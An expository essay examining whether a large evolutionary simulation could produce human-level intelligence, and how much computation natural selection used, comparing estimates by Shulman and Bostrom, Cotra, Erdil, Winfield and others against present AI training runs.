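# Could a large enough evolutionary simulation produce human-level intelligence, and could we know before running it?

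## The claim that evolution could be rerun on a computer

Natural selection, an unplanned process, produced human intelligence. Some researchers conclude that a computer repeating this process on a large enough scale should produce something as intelligent as a person. The computer would run an evolutionary simulation, which copies programs or simulated creatures with variation and lets some of them leave more copies than others. Human-level intelligence here means performance that matches or exceeds that of humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest, following Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They included "exceeds" because software already outperforms people in many fields, and they thought a machine was unlikely to match humans exactly in everything.

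The simplest form of the argument starts from the fact that evolution produced intelligent brains without understanding them or aiming to make them. Computers can carry out the same kind of steps much faster, so enough computing should produce the same result. Most of the disagreement is about how much computing is enough and whether the same steps would usually lead to the same result.

### Evolution as an algorithm

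Natural selection needs variation (individuals differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents) and selection (some individuals leave more offspring than others because of how they differ). None of these depends on flesh or DNA, so a programmer can write them as instructions. Such programs are called genetic algorithms. In *Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell (1995) described them as mimicking biological evolution to solve problems or to model evolving systems.

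The teaching model in Modeling Commons' *Simple Genetic Algorithm* has one of the easiest possible tasks, which is to find a string of binary digits that are all ones. Suppose we start with four random strings of six digits and score each by its number of ones. The two with the highest scores become parents, and the other two have no children. We make children by cutting both parents at the same place and swapping the digits after the cut. Cutting after the third digit gives the first two children below, and cutting after the second gives the other two.

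| Generation 1 | Score | Generation 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110100 (parent) | 3 | 110011 | 4 |
| 001011 (parent) | 3 | 001100 | 2 |
| 010010 | 2 | 111011 | 5 |
| 000100 | 1 | 000100 | 1 |

The average score has risen from 2.25 to 3 and the best from 3 to 5, although two of the children are worse than either parent. Mutation, a random copying error, can supply what the parents lacked. An error that flips the fourth digit of 111011 would complete the task. An error at any of the other five positions would make the string worse, and selection will tend to remove it.

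The score in this example is the fitness function, the rule or process that determines which variants leave copies. In nature, that depends on survival and reproduction in a particular environment, and nobody writes a rule. In a simulation, the designer either writes a score or builds a world in which creatures compete.

The shape of the fitness function matters a great deal. Counting ones works well because each correct digit raises the score, so a string can improve one step at a time. If every string except 111111 had scored zero, selection could not have favored one wrong string over another, and the search would have been guesswork among 64 strings. Guessing is feasible at that length but soon becomes hopeless, because each extra digit doubles the number of strings. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures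 have lived on Earth. Even 10^40 guesses would cover every string only up to a length of about 133 digits, which is far shorter than any genome. Natural selection must therefore have reached human intelligence through intermediate forms that were useful at the time, and a simulation would need a fitness function that offers a similar path.

Genetic algorithms can solve harder problems than this. W. Daniel Hillis, the computer scientist who designed the Connection Machine (an early computer with a very large number of simple processors working at once), used one to evolve programs that sort. Hillis (1996) describes how to evolve a program that puts words in alphabetical order in *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves*. The computer generates, say, a hundred million random sequences of instructions and runs them all. It keeps the 10% that came closest to sorting the words correctly and deletes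 the rest. The survivors produce children by exchanging subroutines, with some mutations, and the process repeats for many generations. The final program sorted perfectly and more efficiently than any program Hillis could have written, but he could not explain how it worked.

The sorting result is decent evidence that selection can find designs the designer could not have come up with. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because testing whether a list is sorted is exact and takes little compute, and a half-sorted list is clearly better than an unsorted one. It is much less clear what would count as partial progress toward a mind.

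### How the argument developed

The comparison between building intelligence and evolving it is about as old as artificial intelligence research. Turing (1950) suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's. Finding a good child program would take many attempts, and Turing compared this search to evolution: the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the search would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it, instead of waiting for one to turn up.

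Turing was describing a method, whereas Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, used evolution as evidence of how hard intelligence is to build. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he pointed out that intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and in molluscs such as the octopus, and concluded that it "need not be so difficult to construct as is sometimes assumed". He compared it to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. He thought weak hardware was holding researchers back. He put the computers of the day at about a millionth of the power of an intelligent nervous system, and thought the gap could close within a decade.

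Moravec also argued that a blind process could have succeeded by searching in stages, first finding good subassemblies and then combining them. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so searching for a complete design all at once quickly becomes unmanageable. With two options for each of twenty parts, there are about a million complete designs, but four subassemblies of five parts each take only 4 × 32 = 128 trials, plus a few more to fit them together. Evolution built cells out of proteins and organs out of cells in roughly this way, and Moravec thought that technology advances the same way, only faster, because people can predict some outcomes and share what they learn. Searching in stages saves trials only if good subassemblies can be told from bad ones before the whole design exists.

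Moravec reworked the essay as *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), and in the 1978 version he made the inference explicit, writing that designing something as good as a naturally evolved thing "is not an impossibly difficult task". He also wrote that nobody should expect to find in nature a device too difficult for human technology to build. This was false of the technology of 1978, since no engineer of the time could have built a housefly. It is much more plausible as a claim about what technology can do eventually, but that claim doesn't support a forecast of ten years.

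John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, criticized the same weak point in an early reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He shared Moravec's general optimism but doubted his conclusions. McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas then current would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that existing computers might achieve it if programmed well enough. In his view, researchers lacked knowledge of what to program, and the existence of human brains does not supply that knowledge.

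Running evolution itself might make such knowledge unnecessary. Hillis favoured this route. He believed that people could in principle engineer a thinking machine piece by piece, but that it would take three hundred years. Engineers split a large project into parts with agreed interfaces, and Hillis saw every reason to think that the brain does not divide up so neatly. (Moravec's saving from subassemblies would shrink for the same reason.) He observed that "we humans were produced by a process that wasn't engineering" and that computers had become fast enough to simulate that process, so it might be possible to make intelligent programs evolve inside them.

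Hillis returned to the idea in October 2016, in Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, part of a filmed interview. He noted that the people behind a recent Go-playing program had adjusted the layout of its neural network by hand, and he wanted an evolutionary process to do that instead. In Web of Stories' *How to create an intelligence*, from the same interview, he sketched a set-up in which evolving machines would first learn to control a box with one switch and one light. Later boxes would have more switches and hidden internal states, and the series would continue through something like video games up to simulations of the human body. The boxes might also evolve to become harder to control. This is a serious attempt at the problem of the half-sorted list, since a graded series of tasks rewards small improvements. Hillis thought the set-up might produce an intelligence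 surpassing that of humans, but he had not started on it.

The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into premises and a conclusion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, and reasoned as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did that, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

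"Before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are disasters, a lack of desire to build such systems, or active efforts to prevent them. The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Chalmers defended it much as Moravec had, arguing that evolution produced human-level intelligence without having intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to produce it much faster.

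He also listed ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have needed outside help, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To deal with these objections, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, because it now covers only cases in which evolution produced intelligence by ordinary means. But the first premise is now harder to support. Hardly any biologist would dispute that evolution produced human intelligence, but the revised premise also claims that it did so without extraordinary luck, which fossil and genetic evidence doesn't obviously settle.

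### Two arguments with a common start

Shulman and Bostrom gave luck a premise of its own. They also noticed that people had been running two arguments together. The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem is fairly easy, and infers that engineers will solve it by some method or other. The argument from evolutionary algorithms infers that running evolution on computers will work. In paraphrase, and with their numbering, the two go like this:

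| Step | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared premise | 1′. Evolution produced human intelligence. | 1′. The same. |
| Shared premise | 2′. If it did, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce. | 2′. The same. |
| Premise about means | 3′. If it is non-hard for evolution, human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers. | 3″. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the optimization that natural selection performed in our past. |
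| Further premise | 4′. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long. | None. |
| Conclusion | 5′. Engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long. | 4″. Before long, genetic algorithms will match some of evolution's results, human-level intelligence included. |

"Non-hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, so that most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the contrasting case, workable designs are so rare, and so hard to reach in small steps, that only one living planet in 10^1000 produces such intelligence. Premise 2′ does not follow from 1′, because the inhabitants of that rare planet would also find that evolution had produced intelligence there.

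Both arguments need 2′. The first uses it to infer that solutions cannot be very scarce if blind search found one without much luck. The second also uses it to determine how large a computer is needed. If 2′ is true, repeating the selection that happened on one planet should usually be enough. Otherwise, one might have to simulate a vast number of planets to get a single success, and premise 3″ would concern the wrong amount of computation.

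Shulman and Bostrom granted premises 1′ and 4′. Premise 3′ troubled them more because it relies on confidence in human engineers, which needs some support other than evolution. Too much of that confidence also undermines the argument, because someone who expects engineers to solve even extremely difficult problems doesn't need evolution as a premise. Premise 3″ seems to avoid this problem, but it is a claim about hardware and cost, and they judged it doubtful.

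Their reason was that repeating evolution by simulating every neuron would take more computing power than another century of steady growth could supply, and nobody could say how much computing a more efficient search would save.

Engineers could also reach human-level intelligence by a method that owes nothing to selection, which would make 5′ true but leave 4″ untested. Evidence for one conclusion is therefore not automatically evidence for the other. Moravec and Chalmers mostly argued from problem difficulty, while Hillis is much closer to the argument from evolutionary algorithms. Moravec's later essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* falls somewhere between the two. In it, engineers would follow the small steps by which natural intelligence evolved, using the history of vertebrate nervous systems as a guide, but would do most of the designing themselves.

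### Possibility, budget and date

Claims about rerunning evolution also differ in strength. The possibility claim is that some finite evolutionary simulation, of unstated size, would produce human-level intelligence. The budgeted claim is that a stated kind of simulation, with a stated amount of computation, would do so with a stated probability. The dated claim is that people will be able to run such a simulation by a stated date.

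The possibility claim is weaker than it sounds, because accepting it commits a person to little more than the view that a program can do what a brain does. Suppose that some program of finite length has human-level intelligence, and that mutation can turn any string into any other. Then a large enough population will eventually contain that program by chance alone, though the population might have to be larger than the universe could hold. The budgeted claim also depends on the structure of the search, and the dated claim adds a forecast about hardware and money. A person can therefore accept the possibility claim and consistently reject the other two.

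Hillis claimed that intelligence could be evolved on a computer, but he became less confident about how much computing power it would take. In 1996 he thought computers were already fast enough to simulate evolution, and he wanted a thinking machine within his lifetime. Twenty years later, in *Evolving an intelligence with the use of computers*, he still thought that "you could evolve an intelligence". By then he had access to millions of times more computing power, but he did not know whether a factor of a million was enough, because he had been "off by a million last time".

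Moravec attached a date to his claim, but the claim was about hardware and machine intelligence in general. Chalmers also gave dates for AI by any route. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it by 2040. He gave no date for evolution in particular, claiming only that if AI is possible at all, a learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it.

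Shulman and Bostrom set out a claim with a date in 4″ but did not endorse it. Premise 3″ contains a budget of sorts, the amount of optimization natural selection performed, but they attached no probability of success to it. They did endorse the more modest claim that the evolutionary record should raise confidence that human-level AI is feasible. So none of these authors made a complete budgeted claim, with both a budget and a probability of success, which somebody with a computer of a given size would need to know what to expect.

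Any of the three is awkward to check, because the direct test is to build the simulation. Turing conceded a similar problem with his forecast for thinking machines, saying that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. Running an evolutionary simulation may not settle much either, since a proponent can always say a failed run was too small, and a successful run will already have produced the intelligence in question.

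## How much computation natural selection used

A budgeted claim has to include an amount of computation. Natural selection is the obvious place to look for one, since it produced human intelligence. Researchers have estimated how much computation it used by counting neurons, counting very small animals, and adding up the energy that reaches the Earth. Some of their figures are totals and some are rates. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so a machine running at 10^16 FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds performs 10^19 FLOP. Totals are easier to compare because they stay the same whether a run takes a year or a century.

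### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation a simulation would need by counting neurons instead of organisms. An evolutionary algorithm usually spends most of its computation on the fitness function, and to tell whether one artificial mind is better than another, a computer would plausibly have to simulate each one's development, learning and thinking. Counting neurons leaves out bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, which vastly outnumber everything else, with 4 to 6 × 10^30 alive today compared with 10^19 insects.

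They assumed that each of the 10^19 insects had 100,000 neurons, about as many as a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. The per-insect figure was deliberately high, because most small insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiplied by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (tiny crustaceans), bringing the total to 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

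The other input is the cost of simulating one neuron for one second, which depends on how much detail the model includes. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so 10^25 neurons over that period come to 3 × 10^41 neuron-seconds. Multiplying by the cost of each kind of model gives a total:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
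| Very simple models of single neurons | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behavior | 1,200,000 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Detailed models that divide each neuron into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to simulate the billion years of evolution in one year. The upper figure is consistent with simulating 10^25 neurons at 10^10 FLOP/s each, sped up a billion times. But the same calculation at 1 FLOP/s per neuron gives a lower figure of 10^34, not 10^31. Reaching 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, far less than any model they list requires. Over the full year, the published range totals 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and the corrected range starts at 3 × 10^41. The correction strengthens their conclusion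 that a straightforward rerun of evolution is out of reach.

### Counting worms

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six guesses, the evolution anchor, was based on how much computation all animal brains had done from the first neurons to modern humans.

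She multiplied the time since neurons appeared by the computation going on at any one moment. Animals split from other complex life about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds. For the second factor she used nematodes, which are tiny and extremely numerous roundworms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at a time. She assumed 10^4 FLOP/s for each, noting that the much-studied species *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons). The calculation is then

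10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.

Leaving people out barely changes the total. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each would add 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms' 10^25, but there have been billions of people for only a tiny part of evolutionary time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, mentions in its summary of Cotra's report that roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had thought for 32 years, their brains would have performed about 10^35 FLOP in all, a millionth of the anchor. On this way of counting, almost all the computation used to evolve human intelligence took place in animals with very little intelligence.

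Cotra's 10^41 is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, partly by luck, because two differences between the estimates cancel. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so her worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, some thirty times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom assumed. Her estimate works out at about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, some thirty times more than their least demanding model. Combining their neuron count and their billion years with her FLOP/s per neuron would give a total of about 10^43.

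She reasoned that if the designs and training methods people invent are at least as efficient as natural selection, 10^41 FLOP should be enough to train a transformative model, and much less might do. For this reason, Ahuja and Schmidt call the figure a "soft upper bound" in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. A developer could use that computation to train one enormous neural network, or a smaller one on far more data, rather than to simulate 10^21 worms. The figure is a weaker guide for an evolutionary simulation, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

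### Counting joules

In the forum post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, the researcher Ege Erdil suggested using energy to set an upper limit on the total computation without counting animals. Computing takes energy, the Earth receives a fairly well-known amount of it, and physics limits how much computing each joule can do.

The limit is Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum entropy that erasing a bit of information must expel into the surroundings. Wolpert and Grochow give this minimum as ln 2 per bit in *The Landauer Limit and Thermodynamics of Biological Systems*. The corresponding minimum energy is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, this is 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, according to the forum essay *Bits per Joule*.

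The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Erdil first divided this by the cost of an erasure at 3 K, roughly the temperature of outer space, and got 10^47 bit erasures a year. He then made four reductions, which Ahuja and Schmidt list in their review:

| Step | Reduction, in orders of magnitude | What remains per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 10^47 erasures |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K | 2 | 10^45 erasures |
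| One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 | 10^42 to 10^43 FLOP |
| Real physical systems use far more energy than the limit | 4 to 5 | 10^37 to 10^39 FLOP |
| Most of the energy does nothing for evolution | 2 to 3 | 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP |

Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. He chose a figure toward the high end to avoid underestimating, and did not claim that animals computed that much.

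A commenter on the post disputed the largest reduction, arguing that brains run much closer to the physical limit than people usually suppose, because a synaptic event consists of many simpler switching events and wiring accounts for most of the energy in any real computer. The dispute matters less than it seems to, because we can use the brain's actual power consumption, about 20 watts, instead of estimating its efficiency from physics. At Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s, that is 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. Erdil's first three reductions together imply between 3 × 10^-15 and 3 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, so the brain falls well inside his range. His estimate then depends on whether 10^15 FLOP/s is the right figure for a brain, which is also uncertain.

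Ahuja and Schmidt also replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human brain, and in a second version with that of the whole body, which uses about five times as much energy for the same thinking. They argued that the result should still be an upper bound, because a person gets more computation from a joule than the average joule of sunlight yields, since much sunlight is reflected into space or warms the air. They estimated 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain and 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the body, both a little below Cotra's figure.

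Ahuja and Schmidt's numbers are hard to reproduce. The formula in their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy in the system by the energy cost of one FLOP. The Earth's energy budget over a billion years is 4 × 10^33 joules, and dividing that by 2 × 10^-14 gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times more than they report. Erdil's allowance for energy that doesn't contribute to evolution would lower this by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to roughly his own estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt's report describes no step that would explain the remaining difference. They published the work as an unpolished draft, and until someone explains the discrepancy, it is a poor reason to lower either of the earlier estimates.

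The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, estimated the energy needed to evolve a human-equivalent AI as E = g × p × e, where g is the number of generations, p the population size, and e the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. He started from the energy used by a simulated robot with a nematode-sized neural network, about 9 joules an hour. A network with as many synapses as a human brain would use 10^10 to 10^12 times more, and a complex creature also takes longer to test, so he put e at about 10^17 joules. He then multiplied by a million, a factor he called very optimistic, to cover generations, populations, co-evolving species and failed runs. The total is 10^23 joules, about 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate.

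Winfield's 10^23 joules would power about 10^35 FLOP on current AI chips, a million times less than Cotra's total for the evolution anchor. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power draw of the world's AI chips at just over 10 gigawatts. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so these chips perform roughly 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Winfield's energy per creature is very high, since 32 years of a human brain's computation at 10^15 FLOP/s would take less than 10^12 joules on the same chips. His total is low because he allowed for only a million creatures, while natural selection had at least 10^30.

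### Where the disagreement comes from

In one unit, the estimates look like this:

| Estimate | What it covers | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end corrected | Simulating 10^25 neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Cotra | 10^21 worm-sized nervous systems for 10^16 seconds | 10^41 |
| Erdil | Computing that the Earth's energy could have supported in a billion years | 10^45 |
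| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain efficiency | The same energy, converted as a brain would | 6 × 10^40 at most, best guess 9 × 10^37 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, body efficiency | The same energy, converted as a body would | 2 × 10^40 at most, best guess 2 × 10^37 |
| Winfield | An artificial run with a million trials, on present chips | 10^35 |

All ten orders of magnitude in Shulman and Bostrom's range come from uncertainty about how much computation it takes to simulate each neuron. The other inputs to their calculation are far less uncertain. Giving insects a few thousand neurons instead of 100,000 would lower the total by between one and two orders of magnitude, and starting 600 million years ago instead of a billion would barely change it. Cotra's range for the number of nematodes covers two orders of magnitude. The energy estimates run into the same problem when they convert joules to FLOP. Ahuja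 and Schmidt note that published estimates of the human brain's computing run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a spread of more than nine orders of magnitude.

So most of the uncertainty is about how much of what a neuron does a computer has to copy, and has little to do with the history of life. Neuroscientists could make progress on that question without running an evolutionary simulation.

Cotra's and Erdil's estimates differ for a different reason. She guessed at the computation done by nervous systems alone, while he set a ceiling on everything living things might have computed, so the two are compatible. If the worms in her estimate computed as efficiently as the brain, they would use about 2 × 10^11 watts, or 6 × 10^18 joules a year, which is less than two millionths of the Earth's energy budget. Erdil's ceiling assumes that evolution could have used between a thousandth and a hundredth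 of that budget.

### Present training runs in evolutionary time

At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s, the computation used to train an AI model can also be converted into seconds of evolution. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train by the estimate Ahuja and Schmidt use, which equals about two seconds of evolution. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 seconds. The largest figure published since then is nearly 10^27 calculations, or just under 100 seconds, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites that figure from the New York Times.

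The reported hardware is consistent with that figure. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), the run used 100,000 graphics processors for 90 to 120 days. If each averaged 10^15 FLOP/s, the processors would have performed between 8 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

The whole evolution anchor is 10^14 times larger. Pooling hardware would not help much. The 15 million H100 equivalents in The Decoder's report could perform 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, so running them all for a year would cover about 13 hours of evolution. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so it could reach 10^25 FLOP/s in the early 2030s. Even that would only match the worms' computing speed, and the simulation would still take hundreds of millions of years.

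The largest training runs have grown faster, by about five times a year according to Epoch AI. Energy makes it very hard to believe that they will reach the size of the anchor, 10^41 FLOP, by the mid-2040s, although twenty more years of that growth would close a gap of 10^14. On present chips, 10^41 FLOP would take 7 × 10^28 joules, more than the Earth's entire energy budget for 17,000 years. Chips will improve, but Landauer's principle limits how far. Even a computer running at that limit at room temperature, with only 100 erasures per FLOP, would use 3 × 10^22 joules, more than fifty years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate. Reversible computers could in principle escape the limit by not erasing information, but nobody has a practical one. Predictions that a run using the full 10^41 FLOP will happen this century are therefore not credible unless somebody finds a much more efficient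 way to search.

The conversion does not measure progress. Ahuja and Schmidt pointed out that, taken literally, it implies that GPT-4 should achieve about as much as the world's nematodes could in one second, and they counted this as a reason to distrust the whole framework. GPT-6 Astra can debug its own code, an ability that no hundred seconds of nematode activity ever produced. Language models achieve more partly because they learn from text written by people, so they start with the products of evolution and culture. They also learn by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every connection in a network to reduce its error, whereas natural selection depends on which animals reproduce. The comparison shows that another kind of computation can be far more productive per FLOP, but not what an evolutionary simulation could do with 10^27 FLOP.

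### Whether neural activity is the right thing to count

All of these estimates measure natural selection's work by the computation in animals' nervous systems, but selection acts on which animals leave offspring, and most of what happens in a worm's nervous system makes no difference to that. If each of Cotra's worms lived for about ten days, or 10^6 seconds, her total consists of 10^31 lives at 10^10 FLOP each. The number of lives measures how many variants evolution tried, and the FLOP per life measures how much computation each trial took. These could change separately. If a quick test could pick out the better worm in a millionth of the operations, the same 10^31 trials would need only 10^35 FLOP. But if the trials had to involve animals as complex as mice from the beginning, the total would be far higher.

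Neurons may also be the wrong starting point for the estimate. Cotra worried that she had left out the precursors of neurons, and that for early animals with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She partly compensated by not lowering her estimate to account for easy improvements she thought people could make on evolution, such as using smaller populations. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's argument that some of the important developments came earlier still, because the way genomes are organized already gives evolution a useful language for describing bodies and brains. If that is right, a simulation that starts with simple nervous systems skips some of the hardest work, which its designers would have to do themselves.

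It is also unclear which animals to count. Nearly all the nematodes that ever lived have no human descendants. Winfield's estimates of the energy used by natural evolution show how much this choice can matter. For a lower bound, he added up the food energy of populations of seven ancestral species, from single cells to early hominids, and got 8 × 10^21 joules. For an upper bound, he took all the solar energy available to living things, which came to 5.7 × 10^30 joules. At a brain's efficiency, these convert to about 4 × 10^35 and 3 × 10^44 FLOP. The narrow count is reasonable if a designer could replace our ancestors' rivals, predators and prey with something simpler. If intelligence evolved because other animals kept getting better too, the simulation has to include many of them. The broad count also makes sense if any of a great many lineages might have produced intelligence and ours happened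 to do so, although in that case it matters whether Earth as a whole was lucky.

Simulating nature may take more computation than nature itself used, so a bound on one doesn't bound the other. Winfield estimated that simulating the nervous system of *C. elegans* takes about 2,000 times as much energy as the living worm uses. Ahuja and Schmidt made a similar point about Erdil's ceiling: if copying a process takes more energy than the process itself, the Earth's energy budget might not be enough to simulate the Earth. They also doubted that FLOP was a suitable unit, and borrowed a comparison with someone trying to predict spaceships from the size of ships, which is easy to measure but leaves out the invention that mattered, the rocket.

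An evolutionary simulation has to run on a computer and will use some definite number of FLOP, but nobody knows which parts of natural evolution it would have to reproduce. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is a fair estimate of the computation needed to run every worm's nervous system for its whole life. A designer might be able to leave most of that out, or might have to add a great deal to it.

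## What a simulated world would add and what better search would save

The evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP covers only animals' nervous systems. A simulation would also have to compute the animals' world, which would raise the estimate. But natural selection was a wasteful way to produce intelligence, and a designer seeking it could probably find it in fewer trials, which would lower the estimate. Either correction could be larger than the ten orders of magnitude that separate the estimates for the neurons.

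### The world outside the brain

Much of what a neuron does depends on signals that began outside the animal. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argued that computing how the neurons behaved also requires computing what they were responding to. He compared this with AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network. Tracking a Go board is trivial because it has only 361 points, but the equivalent for an animal is a landscape with weather, food and other animals.

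Sempere accepted that literally rerunning evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans, but he doubted the estimate of how much computation it would take. Misha Yagudin, whom he quotes, suggested that the importance of leaving the simulated world out of that estimate depends on how much computation the world needs compared with the neurons. If the world adds only 10%, the omission hardly matters, because the estimate was never that precise. If the world needs ten times as much computation as the neurons, the estimate is mistaken, and if it needs 10^10 times as much, the estimate is disastrously wrong.

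Jennifer Lin made a similar criticism in a review of Cotra's report, which Ahuja and Schmidt summarize. She listed three things that a rerun of evolution needs and the anchor leaves out:

- an environment complex enough to stand in for the Earth as it changed over time
- a space of possible brain designs for the search to explore
- bodies, or at least senses and limbs, that connect brains to the environment, so that a better brain leads to better survival

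Evolution can only find a brain that its genetic code can describe, so a programmer has to choose a code that can describe brains like ours. If the programmer fixes the layout of a network and lets only the strengths of its connections evolve, the search may exclude the right design from the start. Lin pointed out that brains combine forward and feedback connections in complicated ways and change their own structure during life, and she thought nobody knew how to specify a space of designs that includes all this.

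She suggested setting an upper limit by estimating the computation needed to search the entire space. That limit would be too high to be useful. Even the worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, has about 91,000 possible one-way connections between pairs of neurons, which allows roughly 10^27,000 wiring diagrams. The size of the space is little help in estimating how much computation a search would need unless we also know how smoothly designs improve from one to the next.

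Lin did not expect the environment to be a technological bottleneck, given the state of virtual reality. She thought running the environment could take up a significant share of the total cost, but did not say how much.

### Cheap worlds

Sempere gave two examples of how much computing power a simulated world might need. Minecraft, a video game set in a landscape made of blocks, needs a computer that performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. His larger example was a supercomputer for simulating the atmosphere, which performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and he noted that simulating the rest of the planet would take more computing power.

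Ahuja and Schmidt turned examples like these into totals. They kept Minecraft but used a smaller atmospheric simulation, on a machine with a peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. They estimated that a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for the atmosphere. But they multiplied by 10^16 seconds, which is about a third of a billion years, so both figures should be about three times higher. They also assumed that a simulated year takes a real year, which overstates the computation needed for the atmosphere. The atmospheric model needs about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per simulated day, so a billion years of weather would take only about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

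None of these adjustments matters much next to the anchor of 10^41 FLOP. Even Sempere's larger machine, running for a billion years, would perform 2 × 10^33 FLOP, a fifty-millionth of that. If one such world were enough, the objection would fail.

But each of these worlds is either small or nearly empty. An ordinary computer running Minecraft simulates the surroundings of one player. The atmospheric model covers the whole planet but contains nothing to eat, climb or hide behind. In Cotra's estimate, 10^21 worms are alive at any moment. As much computation as the neurons need could run 2 × 10^13 Minecraft worlds, so each would have to hold 50 million worms.

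A forum reply to Sempere asked how good a simulated world the existing compute budget would allow. In Cotra's estimate, simulating neurons takes 10^25 FLOP per simulated second. Another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would raise the total by 40%, which is negligible in an estimate this rough. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square meters, the addition would provide a little under 10^12 FLOP/s for every plot of ten meters by ten, about as much as one high-end graphics card. If it were instead divided among ten billion creatures of human size, each could have about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings.

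Each worm would get only about 4,000 FLOP/s this way. Giving every worm the equivalent of a modest graphics card, 10^11 FLOP/s, would bring the total to 10^48 FLOP, ten million times the anchor. The commenter did not think the worms mattered much. That may well be right, but then it is odd to use an anchor in which worms do nearly all the computing. If a designer can neglect the worms' surroundings because worms contribute little to the evolution of intelligence, the designer can probably neglect most of their neurons too.

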